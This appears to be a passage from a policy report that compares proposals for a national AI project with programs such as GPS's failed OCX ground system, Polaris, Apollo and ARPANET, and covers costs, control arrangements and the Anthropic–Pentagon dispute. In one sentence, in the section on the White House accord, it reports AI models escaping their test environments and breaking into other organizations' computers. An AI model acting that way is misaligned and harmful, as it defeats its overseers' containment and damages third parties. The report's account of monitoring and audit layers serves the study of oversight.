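In 2016 the overrun became large enough to trigger a legal review of whether the program should continue. The Pentagon blamed an unrealistic schedule, underestimated cybersecurity costs, poor systems engineering by Raytheon and a lack of government software expertise, according to C4ISRNET's *Raytheon rejects report that $6.2 billion GPS project will be delayed further* (2019). Raytheon accepted that systems engineering was part of the problem but said the causes were complex and it had since made great progress. Raytheon delivered Block 0 in 2017, and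 the Air Force used it for the first GPS III launch in 2018.

GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2019) warned that serious problems might appear only after the government had accepted the system. It recommended an independent check of the full schedule, and the Pentagon declined.

### Acceptance and cancellation

The Space Force, which had taken over GPS from the Air Force, accepted Blocks 1 and 2 of OCX from Raytheon in July 2025, which required several waivers. GAO reports that OCX still could not properly correct for drift in the satellites' clocks, so the Space Force planned to use the old control system for this during the next tests. The defect was significant because GPS works only if the satellites' clocks agree.

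The Space Force then tested OCX with the real satellites, antennas and receivers. The tests found "extensive system issues across all sub-systems," according to Bloomberg Law's *More Problems Found in RTX’s GPS Satellite Control System* (2026). OCX had defects in how it handled M-code, managed the satellites and protected itself from attack. Between September and November 2025, the Space Force compared the work needed to finish OCX with that needed to upgrade the old system, and concluded that finishing OCX was much riskier.

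Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, canceled the program on 17 April 2026. It had cost about $6.27 billion by January, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). GAO puts the cost above $7 billion, perhaps because it converts older spending into 2025 dollars. The Space Force had planned to request another $332 million for fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026).

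GPS kept working because the old control system, which dates from 2007, was still running it. Lockheed had gradually upgraded that system to fly the GPS III satellites and provide basic M-code. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract* reports that Lockheed received another $105 million for upgrades in April 2026. *Lockheed Martin Lands $114M USSF Awards to Modernize GPS* (Jamison, 2026) describes two more orders that September. The old system served as a backup design, much as a second atomic clock had in the 1970s, but the military still cannot fully use the satellites it has paid for.

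### Who was responsible for integration

Raytheon was responsible for making OCX's own parts work together, while the government's program office had to make OCX work with the satellites and receivers, which other companies were building under separate contracts. The office paid for outside "enterprise integrator" services to help. A 2008 Pentagon directive made one assistant secretary responsible for GPS, but GAO found that neither the directive nor a later instruction named a single authority to oversee the system's development.

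In the 1970s Parkinson's office did the integration itself, under superiors who could settle disputes. Its job was also simpler, because it did not have to replace the controls of a system that people worldwide were already using.

Thomas Ainsworth, the Space Force's acting acquisition chief, told Congress in March 2026 that management and systems engineering had failed "both on the government and on the contractor side." RTX, Raytheon's parent company, replied that it had delivered a "mission-capable system," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Eyes Canceling ‘Troubled’ GPS Ground System*. Ainsworth's account fits the record better. Raytheon wrote the defective software, but the government signed the contract too early, kept changing the requirements and discounted its own reviewers' warnings.

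OCX is good evidence that the government managed a large software project badly, but weaker evidence that it would have done better in the 1960s. The cost rose about 70 percent from the 2012 estimate, much less than the average overrun Peck and Scherer found, though they started from earlier estimates. Apollo's software was in similar trouble in 1966, but NASA sent Bill Tindall to make everyone give up features. The Air Force paused OCX in 2013 but kept its ambitious, fixed requirements, and Raytheon never brought the defects under control.

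### Vaccines, space capsules and the Moon

Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, is the best recent evidence that the US government can still act quickly. It supported six possible COVID-19 vaccines, two for each of three technologies, and paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. US regulators authorized the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after the announcement, and a second a week later. They eventually authorized four of the six.

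Operation Warp Speed missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. Pfizer, which made the first authorized vaccine, took no development money from the program, although it had a government order for 100 million doses worth almost $2 billion. Government scientists had worked with Moderna on the second vaccine. Both vaccines also relied on decades of earlier research, much of it publicly funded. The program therefore shows that the government could still fund, buy and coordinate very well in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about whether officials could manage a difficult design for fifteen years.

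NASA's commercial cargo and crew programs lasted longer. NASA told companies what it needed, paid them fixed sums as they reached agreed milestones, and let them own the spacecraft. SpaceX's Dragon capsule first carried cargo to the International Space Station in May 2012. NASA estimated that developing the Falcon 9 rocket in its traditional way would have cost about $4 billion, whereas SpaceX said it had spent around $300 million. The larger figure comes from a cost model, so the exact saving is uncertain, though probably large.

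In 2014 NASA hired Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion to carry astronauts, hoping both would be ready in 2017. SpaceX flew its first crew in May 2020. Boeing flew one in June 2024, but its capsule had so much trouble with its thrusters that NASA brought it back empty and later returned the two astronauts on a SpaceX capsule. The fixed-price contract made Boeing pay for most of its overruns but did not ensure that its capsule worked. NASA avoided a serious failure mainly because it had paid for two capsules.

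**Artemis**, NASA's program to return people to the Moon, has moved more slowly. In 2010 Congress ordered a large new rocket, the Space Launch System, and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. It first flew in November 2022, without a crew. NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches, including the Orion capsule and ground systems, would cost $4.1 billion. In April 2026 Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to make the trip since 1972. Two months earlier, NASA had changed the next mission from a landing to a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to 2028.

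Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to a landing, but NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget at the program's peak, compared with less than half a percent in recent years. Artemis, the current Moon program, also has no rival as frightening as the Soviet Union was in 1961. Some of its slowness therefore comes from lower priority. But its rocket first flew six years late despite using engines and boosters derived from the Space Shuttle, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

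### Fallen, moved or uneven

Much of the ability to design and build has moved to companies. SpaceX developed rockets and capsules that NASA would once have specified in far more detail. But the government had always relied on contractors for most of the building, and giving them more of the work does not guarantee that they can do it. When OCX began, neither Raytheon nor the Air Force had experience with a system that had to meet such strict security rules. Rockwell's GPS contract shows that a company can also lose the knowledge a government expects to buy when the company merges or moves its factory.

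The results are too uneven to show a simple decline. The United States produced OCX and the COVID-19 vaccines within a few years of each other, and the same military service finished the GPS III satellites but failed to finish the software to control them. Differences in the technology explain part of this unevenness. NASA's first commercial capsules had a familiar job, and a company could test one in flight without risking a crew. OCX had to replace many functions at once without interrupting a service people depended on every day.

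The case for decline is strongest for the government's ability to supervise complicated work over many years. Development times have grown, experienced managers have often left too soon, and investigators repeatedly found that program offices lacked expertise. But most of this evidence concerns the Pentagon, and much of it comes from GAO, which looks for problems. There are no comparable staffing records for a broad group of programs from the 1960s, so it is hard to say how much this ability has declined.

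The Space Force is now trying to learn from OCX. Its next GPS ground contract, planned for mid-2028, would combine maintenance with frequent small upgrades instead of replacing everything at once, according to DefenseScoop. This should make mistakes cheaper to correct, but the Space Force will still need engineers who can recognize them. Its rocket launch program has already warned GAO that it lost staff to the 2025 resignations and a hiring freeze as it prepares for a large increase in launches.

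## Proposals for a government AI project and the precedents they cite

Few people who want a national AI project think government employees should run it day to day. Most proposals since 2024 would leave the research to private companies and differ mainly over how much the government would direct, pay for or own. They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, more often than any other precedent, including the four programs in this report.

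### The main proposals

*IV. The Project* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) made the best-known case for a government AI project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be under way by about 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the result might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than nationalization, perhaps as a joint venture between the labs, cloud computing companies and the government.

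His reasons were that private companies could not keep Chinese spies out, that competition would tempt the labs to neglect safety, and that no chief executive should command what would in effect be the country's most powerful weapon.

Aschenbrenner's precedents are mostly about when governments act. The US government was slow to take the atomic bomb seriously, giving the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first, and then committed fully in December 1941. It changed course just as suddenly over Covid in March 2020. Boeing used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner, which he took as a sign that private AI products could follow a military project. None of this is evidence that the government would manage the project well. Aschenbrenner admitted he was "not confident that a government project would be competent" in a crisis, but he thought leaving superintelligence to startups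 would be worse.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at every mental task). The commission wanted Congress to fund the leading AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating, which requires manufacturers to fill those orders first. The rating system is based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president direct some private production for national defense. Despite comparing the program to the Manhattan Project, the commission said little about who would be in charge.

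Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed over 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a much more detailed proposal. Most of the energy, defense and national security experts they asked, including some in the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore wanted private labs to build the AI under the supervision of the Department of Energy, which would closely monitor security, whether the AI stayed under human control, and who could give it orders.

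The project would be difficult to fund. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris suggested that private investors should keep funding the models and share the profits from any that were safe to sell, while the government paid for security and oversight. They did not expect the AI project to be as secret as the Manhattan Project, because everyone they consulted thought the AI project's electricity use would reveal it. Of the nuclear precedents, they relied most on the chain of command, which is supposed to stop any one person from using the weapons unchecked.

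Others have called for a "Warp Speed for AI," after Operation Warp Speed, which paid rival companies for COVID-19 vaccines but left the companies private. A close copy would presumably fund several labs or data centers before anyone knew which approach would work best. The government would also have to specify what it was buying, which is harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a vaccine.

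The journalist Spencer Ackerman went furthest in his column of 30 October 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public could not leave to a few rich men. Many readers thought he wanted a bailout, and one told him about the French nationalizations of the 1980s, in which the state paid owners huge sums. Ackerman replied that the AI companies' owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

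The government would probably need a new law to seize AI companies, because Congress let the requisition power in the original Defense Production Act lapse in 1953. It would also have to pay for the companies, since the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property.

People who expect **soft nationalization** think the government will gradually gain control of the labs through contracts, security rules, early access to new models and perhaps some shares, rather than take them over all at once. The labs would remain private but could do little of importance without the government's consent. Aschenbrenner's forecast is fairly similar, except that he expected the process to end in a merger.

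### Five forms of state control

The proposals mix five arrangements that would give the government quite different jobs.

| Form | Who builds the models | What the government controls | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | A public agency | Staff, research and facilities | Naval Research Laboratory |
| Program office | Private labs under contract | Goals, money and acceptance of the work | Polaris |
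| Merged project | One team drawn from several labs | The joint project's goals and security | The 1973 merger that produced GPS |
| Equity stake | Private labs | Whatever rights its shares carry | None of the four programs |
| Regulation with audits | Private labs | Rules and inspections | PERT/Cost |

Schneier and Sanders's plan for public agencies modeled on the national laboratories is the clearest proposal for a state laboratory, though contractors run most of the national laboratories. Contractors also ran much of the Manhattan Project. The Army was in charge, but the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, and DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford. The project was organized more like Polaris than like a laboratory of civil servants, so people who cite it are mostly citing another case of a government managing contractors.

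The commission's plan and Harris and Harris's plan come closest to a program office, but neither would give the government as much technical authority as Raborn's Special Projects Office had over Polaris. That office decided how to trade the missile's range against its delivery date. Under Harris and Harris's plan, the Department of Energy would supervise security and control while the labs made most of the decisions about how to build the models. This division could go wrong as GPS IIF did in the 1990s, when the Air Force handed responsibility for the system to its contractor and relaxed its own inspections. Harris and Harris do want close monitoring, but the government would need people who could recognize problems.

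Merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI work into one project would resemble the start of GPS, when the Pentagon ordered the Air Force, Navy and Army to combine their competing navigation projects. But the Pentagon had authority over all three services, while a merger of the AI labs would have to satisfy the companies' shareholders unless Congress forced them to join.

An equity stake would let taxpayers share in the profits, as Mazzucato recommends, but a small shareholder cannot tell a company what to build. Some Republicans support the idea, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls their support hypocritical after years of denouncing Democrats as socialists. Thierer objects to government control as well as ownership. In his essay for the R Street Institute, he argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political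 control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

Regulation leaves the most work to the companies. Its closest precedent is PERT/Cost, which the Pentagon used to check on its contractors' work. But the Pentagon was paying for that work and could require PERT/Cost in its contracts, whereas a regulator of AI labs would need a law or the labs' agreement.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission was the closest the federal government had come to running a frontier AI lab by early December 2026. President Trump created it in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In his order, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy leads it, and much of the work takes place at the national laboratories.

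The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists the first year's results. The mission started 297 research projects at 369 institutions and brought a supercomputer called Lux online in less than a year. One call for proposals, worth $293 million, drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The projects include Prometheus, a partnership of 32 organizations that will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. Another, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours.

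The last 18 of the 297 projects, including 12 second-phase projects, came in October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the second-phase awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each.

These figures show that the department can organize and fund research quickly, but not yet that science has become more productive. An outsider would also have trouble telling when productivity had doubled, so the goal is less clear than landing on the Moon.

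Genesis most resembles ARPA's computing office, IPTO, because it mainly funds researchers and gives them better computers. But IPTO concentrated its money on a few universities, while Genesis has spread its projects over hundreds of institutions. Genesis also relies on industry for much of its AI, with its partners providing $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources. Its purpose is to use AI in science, whereas a frontier lab aims to build the most capable general-purpose models.

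Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, describes his aim as an "Internet of Science." Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis. If the claims are right, the mission is partly funded at the expense of other scientists' work, much as the Navy gave up a seaplane and two other missiles for Polaris.

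### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon came closer to compelling a lab in a dispute it began with Anthropic in January 2026 over military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that could attack without human control, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company comply.

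The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from military contracts. Anthropic sued in March. In August, a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) calls the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

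The blacklisting, though, achieved little as a way of controlling a lab. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, a military system for analyzing data. Anthropic lost a customer but kept its models and its rules. In the 1960s, ARPA paid for so much of universities' research that Lawrence Roberts could make reluctant ones join the ARPANET by threatening their computing money. The Pentagon had less leverage over Anthropic, which had many other customers.

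This fits poorly with the soft nationalization view, which expects contracts to give the government increasing control. If the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act and won in court, the government would have a much stronger precedent for directing a lab's work.

### The White House accord

Other federal steps have been voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their most capable AI systems for cyber operations. The review could last 30 days, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a release.

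On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord followed several incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and, in some cases, broke into other organizations' computers.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

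1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it created no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation and says it refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start."

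Trump then set up a task force to deal with the companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. By mid-October, the task force was telling labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Most recently, on 3 December, the White House published the accord's first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

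The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But companies can miss them without breaking the law, and the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. On OCX, the failed GPS control system, Pentagon officials were free to ignore the independent reviewers who predicted its delays, and mostly did. An AI company's board could also ignore its auditor, and the accord gives the government no power to overrule the board.

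## How far a frontier AI lab resembles the earlier programs

No single Cold War program closely resembles a frontier AI lab. A lab's goal is as open-ended as that of IPTO, ARPA's computing office, but its work costs more than Apollo did, and most of its customers are outside the government. The table below compares eight features of a lab with the four programs. The matches are judgments, and some are close calls.

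| Feature | A frontier AI lab in 2026 | Fits best | Fits worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Better models, with no finishing point | IPTO's computing research | Apollo |
| Expertise at the start | Mostly inside private labs | Apollo guidance | Polaris |
| Staff and pay | Large teams that depend on a few very well-paid people | Apollo guidance | ARPANET |
| Capital | Huge spending on chips, buildings and power | Apollo | ARPANET |
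| Speed of revision | Weeks or months | ARPANET | GPS |
| Customer | Businesses, the public and governments | GPS | Polaris |
| Secrecy | Public products, private methods | GPS | ARPANET |
| Consequences of failure | Possible harm to people with no part in the work | Polaris | ARPANET |

### Goals, people and customers

Apollo had a goal that anyone could see had been met, landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, but an AI lab has no such end point. Former lab engineer jhallard says in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that labs have no dependable recipe for a better model and that the target keeps moving as competitors advance. A lab can still set a test for one model, much as ARPA asked for four working switching computers by the end of 1969, but once the model passes, the lab starts on the next one.

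A government AI project would also have several goals, probably including military advantage, safety and economic growth. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, describes the same difficulty in federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. That research was supposed to protect the environment, diversify the country's energy supply and produce technology that companies could sell, and these aims sometimes conflicted. People have generally considered it less successful than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, even though it cost more than either.

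Most of the expertise in frontier AI is in the labs, just as the expertise for Apollo's guidance system was at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory when NASA ordered it. The Navy was better placed with Polaris because it already employed Levering Smith and other rocket engineers. A government that took over an AI lab could seize its computers and models, but jhallard argues that much of the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads. Researchers learn which experiments to trust partly by working out why earlier ones failed.

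Pay is a bigger problem than it was in the 1960s. By jhallard's estimate, a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th, and many of the most important people are already rich. Federal pay limits would make it very hard to hire them as civil servants. But a program office needs far fewer people than a laboratory does. If the government hired 90 experts, the number of staff first authorized for the Polaris office, and paid each of them $1 million a year, it would spend $90 million a year, very little compared with the cost of the computers. The obstacle is the law on federal pay, and there are ways around it. Nearly half of the people in Bradford Parkinson's GPS office, for example, came from the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation and were not civil servants.

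AI models are much closer to the software on the ARPANET's switching computers, which was fairly easy to change, than to the hardware of a GPS satellite, which nobody could replace in orbit. jhallard thinks a model handed to the military and then not updated would fall behind the best commercial ones within about three months. An acquisition system that takes eleven years to deliver a typical major weapon is badly suited to buying such a product.

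Of the four programs, GPS has the users most like a frontier AI lab's, because both civilians and the military use it. Like a lab, it is also partly open and partly secret. GPS gives everyone one signal and encrypts another, while labs let the public use their models but usually keep their training methods secret. The ARPANET's builders, by contrast, published their designs. GPS differs from a lab in that civilians have never paid for its signal, whereas a lab needs its customers' payments to buy more computers.

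When the first two ARPANET sites tried to connect, a computer crashed, which was the worst that could have happened. An accident with Polaris could have killed people outside the program. A serious AI failure could also harm outsiders, so Polaris is the better match, although AI labs sell their products to the public and the Polaris program did not.

The most awkward feature of a government AI lab would be that it combines an open-ended goal with an enormous cost. IPTO could keep its goals vague because its projects were small, and NASA could ask for billions because Congress knew what it was buying. An AI project would have neither advantage. Labs limit the risk by trying ideas in smaller training runs first, but jhallard says that full-sized runs sometimes disappoint and that finding out why takes a lot of work.

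### What a project on the Manhattan scale would cost today

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of U.S. GDP in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculate that the same share of today's economy would be about $122 billion a year. They put the Moon program's share at 0.8 percent because they count all of NASA's spending, not just Apollo's.

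Their estimate implies a GDP of $122 billion ÷ 0.004, or $30.5 trillion, in mid-2025. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, put growth at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before adjusting for inflation. If the economy had grown that fast for the fifteen months after Berg and Ho wrote, the calculation would be:

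GDP = $30.5 trillion × 1.062^1.25 ≈ $32.9 trillion

0.4 percent of GDP ≈ $132 billion

This may be slightly high, since the economy grew more slowly in the spring of 2026, but the error is too small to affect the comparison with private spending.

| Annual spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo share, 0.4% of GDP | 132 |
| NASA's peak share, 0.8% of GDP | 263 |
| Planned capital spending by four technology companies in 2026 | 720–740 |

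The last row is the total of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's own spending forecasts as of October, as added up by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports a similar total, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The four companies plan to spend about five and a half times what a Manhattan-sized project would cost, or roughly 2.2 percent of GDP. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they would spend the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in about eight weeks.

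The comparison overstates private AI investment in some ways. The figures are company-wide totals, and Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. The companies also build outside the United States, and they use much of their equipment to serve customers instead of training new models. But the four companies would match the Manhattan Project's share if only about 18 percent of the $730 billion went to AI, and the true proportion is almost certainly much higher. The total also excludes other companies that are building large AI data centers, such as xAI.

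A government project could still speed things up by using more computers to train a single model. Berg and Ho estimate how large a training run the government could fund by spending NASA's share, which was $244 billion a year in mid-2025, for three years. They assume that 80 percent goes on computing hardware, that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, and that the chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their full speed. They get about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, more than 5,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. At $132 billion a year, the same formula gives about 6.4 × 10²⁸ operations.

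They also estimate that pooling the country's existing AI computers would give the largest project four or five times the computing power it would otherwise have, and bring the next increase in scale forward by about a year. They expected private spending to grow to roughly the level of their imagined project anyway, and it has since gone well past that level, so the main thing the government could add is to concentrate computing power in one project. But computers that train one national model cannot also serve paying customers or run a competitor's experiments.

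Spending could also exceed the plan. The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's original estimate at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project cost $2.2 billion through 1946, about fifteen times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department in effect a blank check while knowing almost nothing about the work. Congress could hardly do the same for a project that needed $132 billion every year.

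The historian Tooze (2026) argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* that the comparison with the Manhattan Project fails mainly because private investors are paying for AI. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. According to Fitzgerald, by the end of September Google alone had promised $924 billion in future purchases, about seven years of spending at the Manhattan Project's rate. A government that took control of the industry would have to honor such promises or face the consequences of breaking them.

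### Why the precedents might apply

Security is a strong argument for a government project. Armies and intelligence agencies are used to facing foreign spies, whereas a company has to weigh the cost of protection against the speed of its research. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an Army general and a researcher at the think tank point out that the Army supported the scientists who invented the atomic bomb by buying the land, building whole towns in under two years, supplying water and power, and running a large counterintelligence operation. They think the Army could help build and guard AI data centers in much the same way.

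This role is more modest and believable than running the research, although one of the two authors has an obvious interest in giving the Army more to do. They admit that AI depends on a large network of companies using mostly known methods, so a few closed sites would not be enough. The original secrecy was also imperfect, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Still, an AI company defending itself against a foreign intelligence service would probably welcome the help.

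A government can also wait longer for results. GPS went years without an eager customer, which no investor would have tolerated. AI investors are already becoming impatient. Fitzgerald calculates that the four big spenders had $62 billion left over after capital spending in the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from the year before. If they have to cut back, they will probably protect the products that earn money and drop more speculative research.

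Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want public money for that kind of research because they think private companies are betting too heavily on one technical approach, and that China might gain an advantage by pursuing another. IPTO similarly made computer graphics a priority before many companies would pay for it. But the government can lose patience too. GPS lost about 30 percent of a multiyear budget in 1979, and Chessen and Martell's plan would cost far more than GPS did.

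The program offices are the most useful precedent for managing talent. Raborn's Polaris office directed Lockheed, and Parkinson's GPS office directed Rockwell, without putting the companies' engineers on the federal payroll. An AI program office could likewise leave researchers in their present jobs at their present salaries and control the work it paid for. It would need a few people who could tell a real result from an exaggerated one. The government found such people for Polaris and GPS because the military services had spent years training them, but it has fewer to draw on in AI.

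### Single customers and widely used technology

Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) make the most careful objection to these precedents in *Technology policy and global warming*, where they argue against copying the Manhattan Project or Apollo to develop clean energy. In both projects, a federal agency designed, paid for and managed the work. The government was effectively the only customer, so it did not matter whether anyone else could afford the result or wanted to use it.

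Clean energy has to spread through thousands of businesses and households, each with different needs. The first version of a new technology is usually expensive and unreliable, and it improves as people use it and report what goes wrong. A central project that aims for one breakthrough misses most of this learning. Mowery and colleagues also think no one can know in advance which designs will turn out best, so they want several agencies and companies to try different ones.

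Most of this applies to AI. Businesses use the same model for customer service, programming and drug research, and a lab learns a lot from how they use it. The government would be a poor judge of whether a model suited all these purposes, just as the Pentagon in 1973 could not have listed the uses of GPS.

Mowery and colleagues describe American computing as a success for federal policy. Several agencies paid for research, so no single office set the direction, and the military bought early computers and chips at high prices, which helped new firms survive. The Pentagon often made a company share its designs with a second supplier. In networking, Britain and France had good researchers and working networks by the early 1970s, but the ARPANET was larger and connected a wider variety of institutions. The government had put an early version into wide use, and the users improved it.

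The objection is therefore strong against a merged national lab but weak against a government that funds and buys from several labs. AI also differs from clean energy in that people already pay for it, whereas power companies had little reason to replace cheap coal while nobody charged them for the damage it did. A government AI project would not have to persuade anyone to adopt the technology, so it could concentrate on things that customers do not pay for, such as protecting models from theft, and leave ordinary products to companies.

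### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon does damage when someone launches it, whereas an AI model does harm after a company releases it to the public, when some users attack computer networks or try to make biological weapons. Nothing in the nuclear field resembles releasing such a powerful tool to everyone and then continuing to improve it.

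General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had to keep outsiders from getting a weapon or the knowledge of how to build it. An AI project that sold its models would have to be designed to let outsiders use them and to monitor that use. Physical security at the laboratory would protect the models from theft, but it would not stop customers from misusing them.

Supporters of a national project can answer that they are borrowing a form of organization, so AI does not have to resemble the bomb. The Army's way of working with DuPont might suit an AI project even if the two technologies have nothing else in common. This answer is fair if the project is about building and protecting models, but much weaker if supporters also use the bomb to explain why the work must be secret or why one country has to win a race.

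Gibbons does find the comparison useful on one point, the danger of giving a single person too much power. The president alone can order a nuclear attack, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Nationalization would not solve this by itself. If the president controlled the national lab as completely as the nuclear arsenal, the decision would pass from one person to another. Chessen and Martell similarly object that the Manhattan model would concentrate power and make the public suspicious. They prefer Apollo because NASA worked in the open and was run by civilians. But openness was less risky for Apollo, since knowing how to reach the Moon would not help outsiders do much harm.

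### Whether officials can choose the right technology

In his essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer objects to government ownership on the grounds of competition. He argues that a competitive market is a way to find out which ideas work, because many firms try different things and most of them fail. He expects stagnation if the government buys an AI company or takes some of its shares, because officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical designs and applications to develop. He would use general regulations to deal with AI's risks and broad taxes to distribute its profits.

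History partly supports him. IPTO's directors chose most of their projects well, but they also paid for the ILLIAC IV supercomputer and left researchers outside a few favored universities with little chance of funding. A director who made a comparable mistake with $132 billion a year could hold back the whole field.

However, a government can pay for competition instead of replacing it. The Navy had a backup design for the second Polaris missile, and Operation Warp Speed supported six vaccines. The private market is also less varied than Thierer suggests, if Chessen and Martell are right that most of its money goes to one approach. And markets are bad at preventing harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Thierer's general regulations might prevent such harm well enough without public ownership, but the officials who enforced them would still need to understand the technology.

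He also treats quite different proposals as one. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. That could give the government a great deal of influence over research, or almost none, depending on the shares' voting rights.

### Whether the researchers would stay

jhallard imagines in some detail how government pressure might ruin a lab. The government first demands access to an existing model, then a newer one, and finally a version with some of its restrictions removed. The lab gives in after a legal fight. Nobody resigns at first, but people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers then leave over the course of a month.

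Managers then have to reorganize teams, investors lower their valuation of the company, and the lab struggles to pay for computers it has already ordered. The government rescues the lab and asks for board seats and more secret work. Employees without security clearances can no longer talk freely to those who have them. Customers notice that the product is falling behind, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

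Boeing lost much of its knowledge of how to build GPS satellites when the work moved without the experienced people. AI researchers can leave even more easily, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But this thought experiment assumes that the lab resists and that the government targets only that lab. Engineers worked long hours on Polaris and Apollo because they believed in the work, and some AI researchers might feel the same about a national project, especially during a war. If the government put every American lab under the same rules, unhappy researchers would also have fewer places to go.

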